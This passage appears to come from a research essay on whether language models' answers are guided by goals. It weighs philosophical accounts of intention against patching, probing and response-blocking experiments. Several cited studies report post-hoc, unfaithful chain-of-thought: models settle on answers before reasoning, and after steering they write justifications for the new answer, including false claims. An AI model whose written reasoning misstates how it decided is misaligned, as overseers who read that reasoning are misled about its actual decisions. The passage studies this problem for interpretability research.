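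Causal deviance is another difficulty. The paper discusses Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The definition gives the right result, that Louis didn't intend this, but only because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Davidson's climber knows that loosening his grip would make the other man fall. If the other man were certain to fall anyway, holding on would be just as good for the climber, so the fall is intentional under the definition if loosening his grip was a choice. But whether it was a choice is the question that basic deviance raises. The definition works better for accidental matches that come from habit than for those that come from a breakdown.

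### Depending on a goal without being guided by it

An answer can change with the goal even if the goal only shifts the model's preference. For example, the need for the car decided GPT-OSS-120B's answer at ten metres, but only because the model's preference for walking was weak. The same need might not decide the answer if the preference for the usual advice were stronger.

Testing more distances wouldn't have exposed this from the answers alone, because the model recommended driving at every distance and only the strength of its preference varied.

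### Being guided by a goal without depending on it

The opposite problem arises when a model has a backup way to reach the same answer. Suppose a model answers the question about the delivered feathers and steel by comparing their weights, but would have recalled the old riddle if the comparison had failed. Erasing the goal then leaves the answer unchanged, so the goal seems to have had no effect even though it guided the original answer.

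The formal definition of intention is a poor test of guidance in some cases where there is a backup. It implies that an agent doesn't intentionally cause an outcome that it believes will happen whatever it does. This is sensible in the paper's example of a spy who signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If nobody receives the signal and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy didn't bring that about. But suppose a second program would change any other answer to "drive", and the model has information about this program. Under the definition, the model then didn't intend to get the car there, even if it worked out the answer from the goal and the program never had to act. That may be reasonable for intention, but it would be wrong to conclude that the goal didn't guide the answer.

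*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) describes *response blocking*, a way to try to stop backup components from reacting when researchers change an earlier part of the model. Researchers hold chosen later components at their normal output while making the change. This helps only if they know which components provide the backup, and even then the normal outputs may already contain some of the information they want to exclude.

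Replacing the goal is often more informative than erasing it, because researchers can choose a new goal for which the default answer is wrong. If the model's answer follows the new goal, the goal can override the default. That makes it more likely, though not certain, that the goal also guided the answer when the default was right.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Checking whether a model's reasoning mentions the goal would be much simpler, but the model may have settled on its answer before writing the reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They trained probes to predict each model's final answer from its internal activity just before it began to reason.

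Each probe's score was how often it would rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. On questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, every probe scored at least 0.98. On logical deduction, where written reasoning raised the models' accuracy by about ten percentage points on average, the scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

The researchers then pushed the models' internal activity towards the opposite answer while the models were reasoning. This often changed the answer, and the written reasoning changed to support the new one. In one case, a model justified its new answer by claiming that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In others, the model stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. A reader who saw only the text could easily mistake such an argument for the cause of the answer.

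Larger models show a similar pattern on easy questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On questions that mostly needed recall, probes could often identify the final answer well before the written reasoning revealed it. On difficult science questions, the probes became accurate more gradually, and for DeepSeek-R1 they improved at almost the same rate as a second model reading the text.

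Nwadike and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate reasoning by checking whether the written steps are valid and faithful to how the model reached its answer. This check is most promising for problems that need many steps, since a model can't complete them all before it starts writing. The car-wash question needs very few, so a model can more easily reach its answer first and write the reasoning afterwards.

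A model could still use the goal to choose "drive" before writing a word, and then write an explanation that played no part in the choice. Changing the written reasoning can also change the answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced it with reasoning that supported the wrong answer, every model changed its answer to more than half of the anachronism questions. Written reasoning therefore can't establish whether a goal guided an answer.

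### Has anyone run the internal test?

Several studies have used patching on related problems. *Generalization or Memorization* (2025) describes patching activity from a mathematics problem that a model works out into a question that it answers with a memorised misconception. The two prompts differ in almost every way, so a change in the answer wouldn't show that the goal was responsible. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) keeps the prompt and its constraints the same, but patches between runs with long reasoning switched on and off.

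*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) seems to come closest to the test needed here. It uses 100 everyday scenarios like the car wash, each with and without a hidden constraint. A probe on the last token's vector detected whether the constraint applied with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. Some of this accuracy may come from differences in wording, because the probes were already at least 80% accurate by layer 3, which is early for a model to have worked out an unstated requirement.

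The researchers then took the vector from a prompt that stated the constraint and put it into the prompt that left it unstated. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 590 in Qwen3-14B (an increase of 6.38 in the log odds), but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B.

The Qwen3-14B result probably reflects more than a copied answer. When the researchers put the same kind of vector into prompts without the constraint, where the other action was correct, the log-odds of the right answer fell by only 0.84. A copied answer should have lowered them much more. The paper mentions a check using vectors from unrelated scenarios but reports no result, so the effect may not be specific to each scenario's constraint.

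Li and colleagues' own behavioural results cast doubt on their conclusion that GPT-OSS-20B contains the information but doesn't use it. Stating the constraint raised the model's accuracy from 76.5% to 94.1%, so the information must have influenced the answer somehow. The patch covered only one layer and one token, and the researchers acknowledge that a broader patch might work.

The experiment also never replaced one goal with another. The prompt that supplied the vector had the same goal and constraint as the prompt that received it, and the only difference was that the supplying prompt stated the constraint. The result for Qwen3-14B shows that a clearer representation of the constraint can change the answer, but it does not show whether the goal had guided the answers that were already right.
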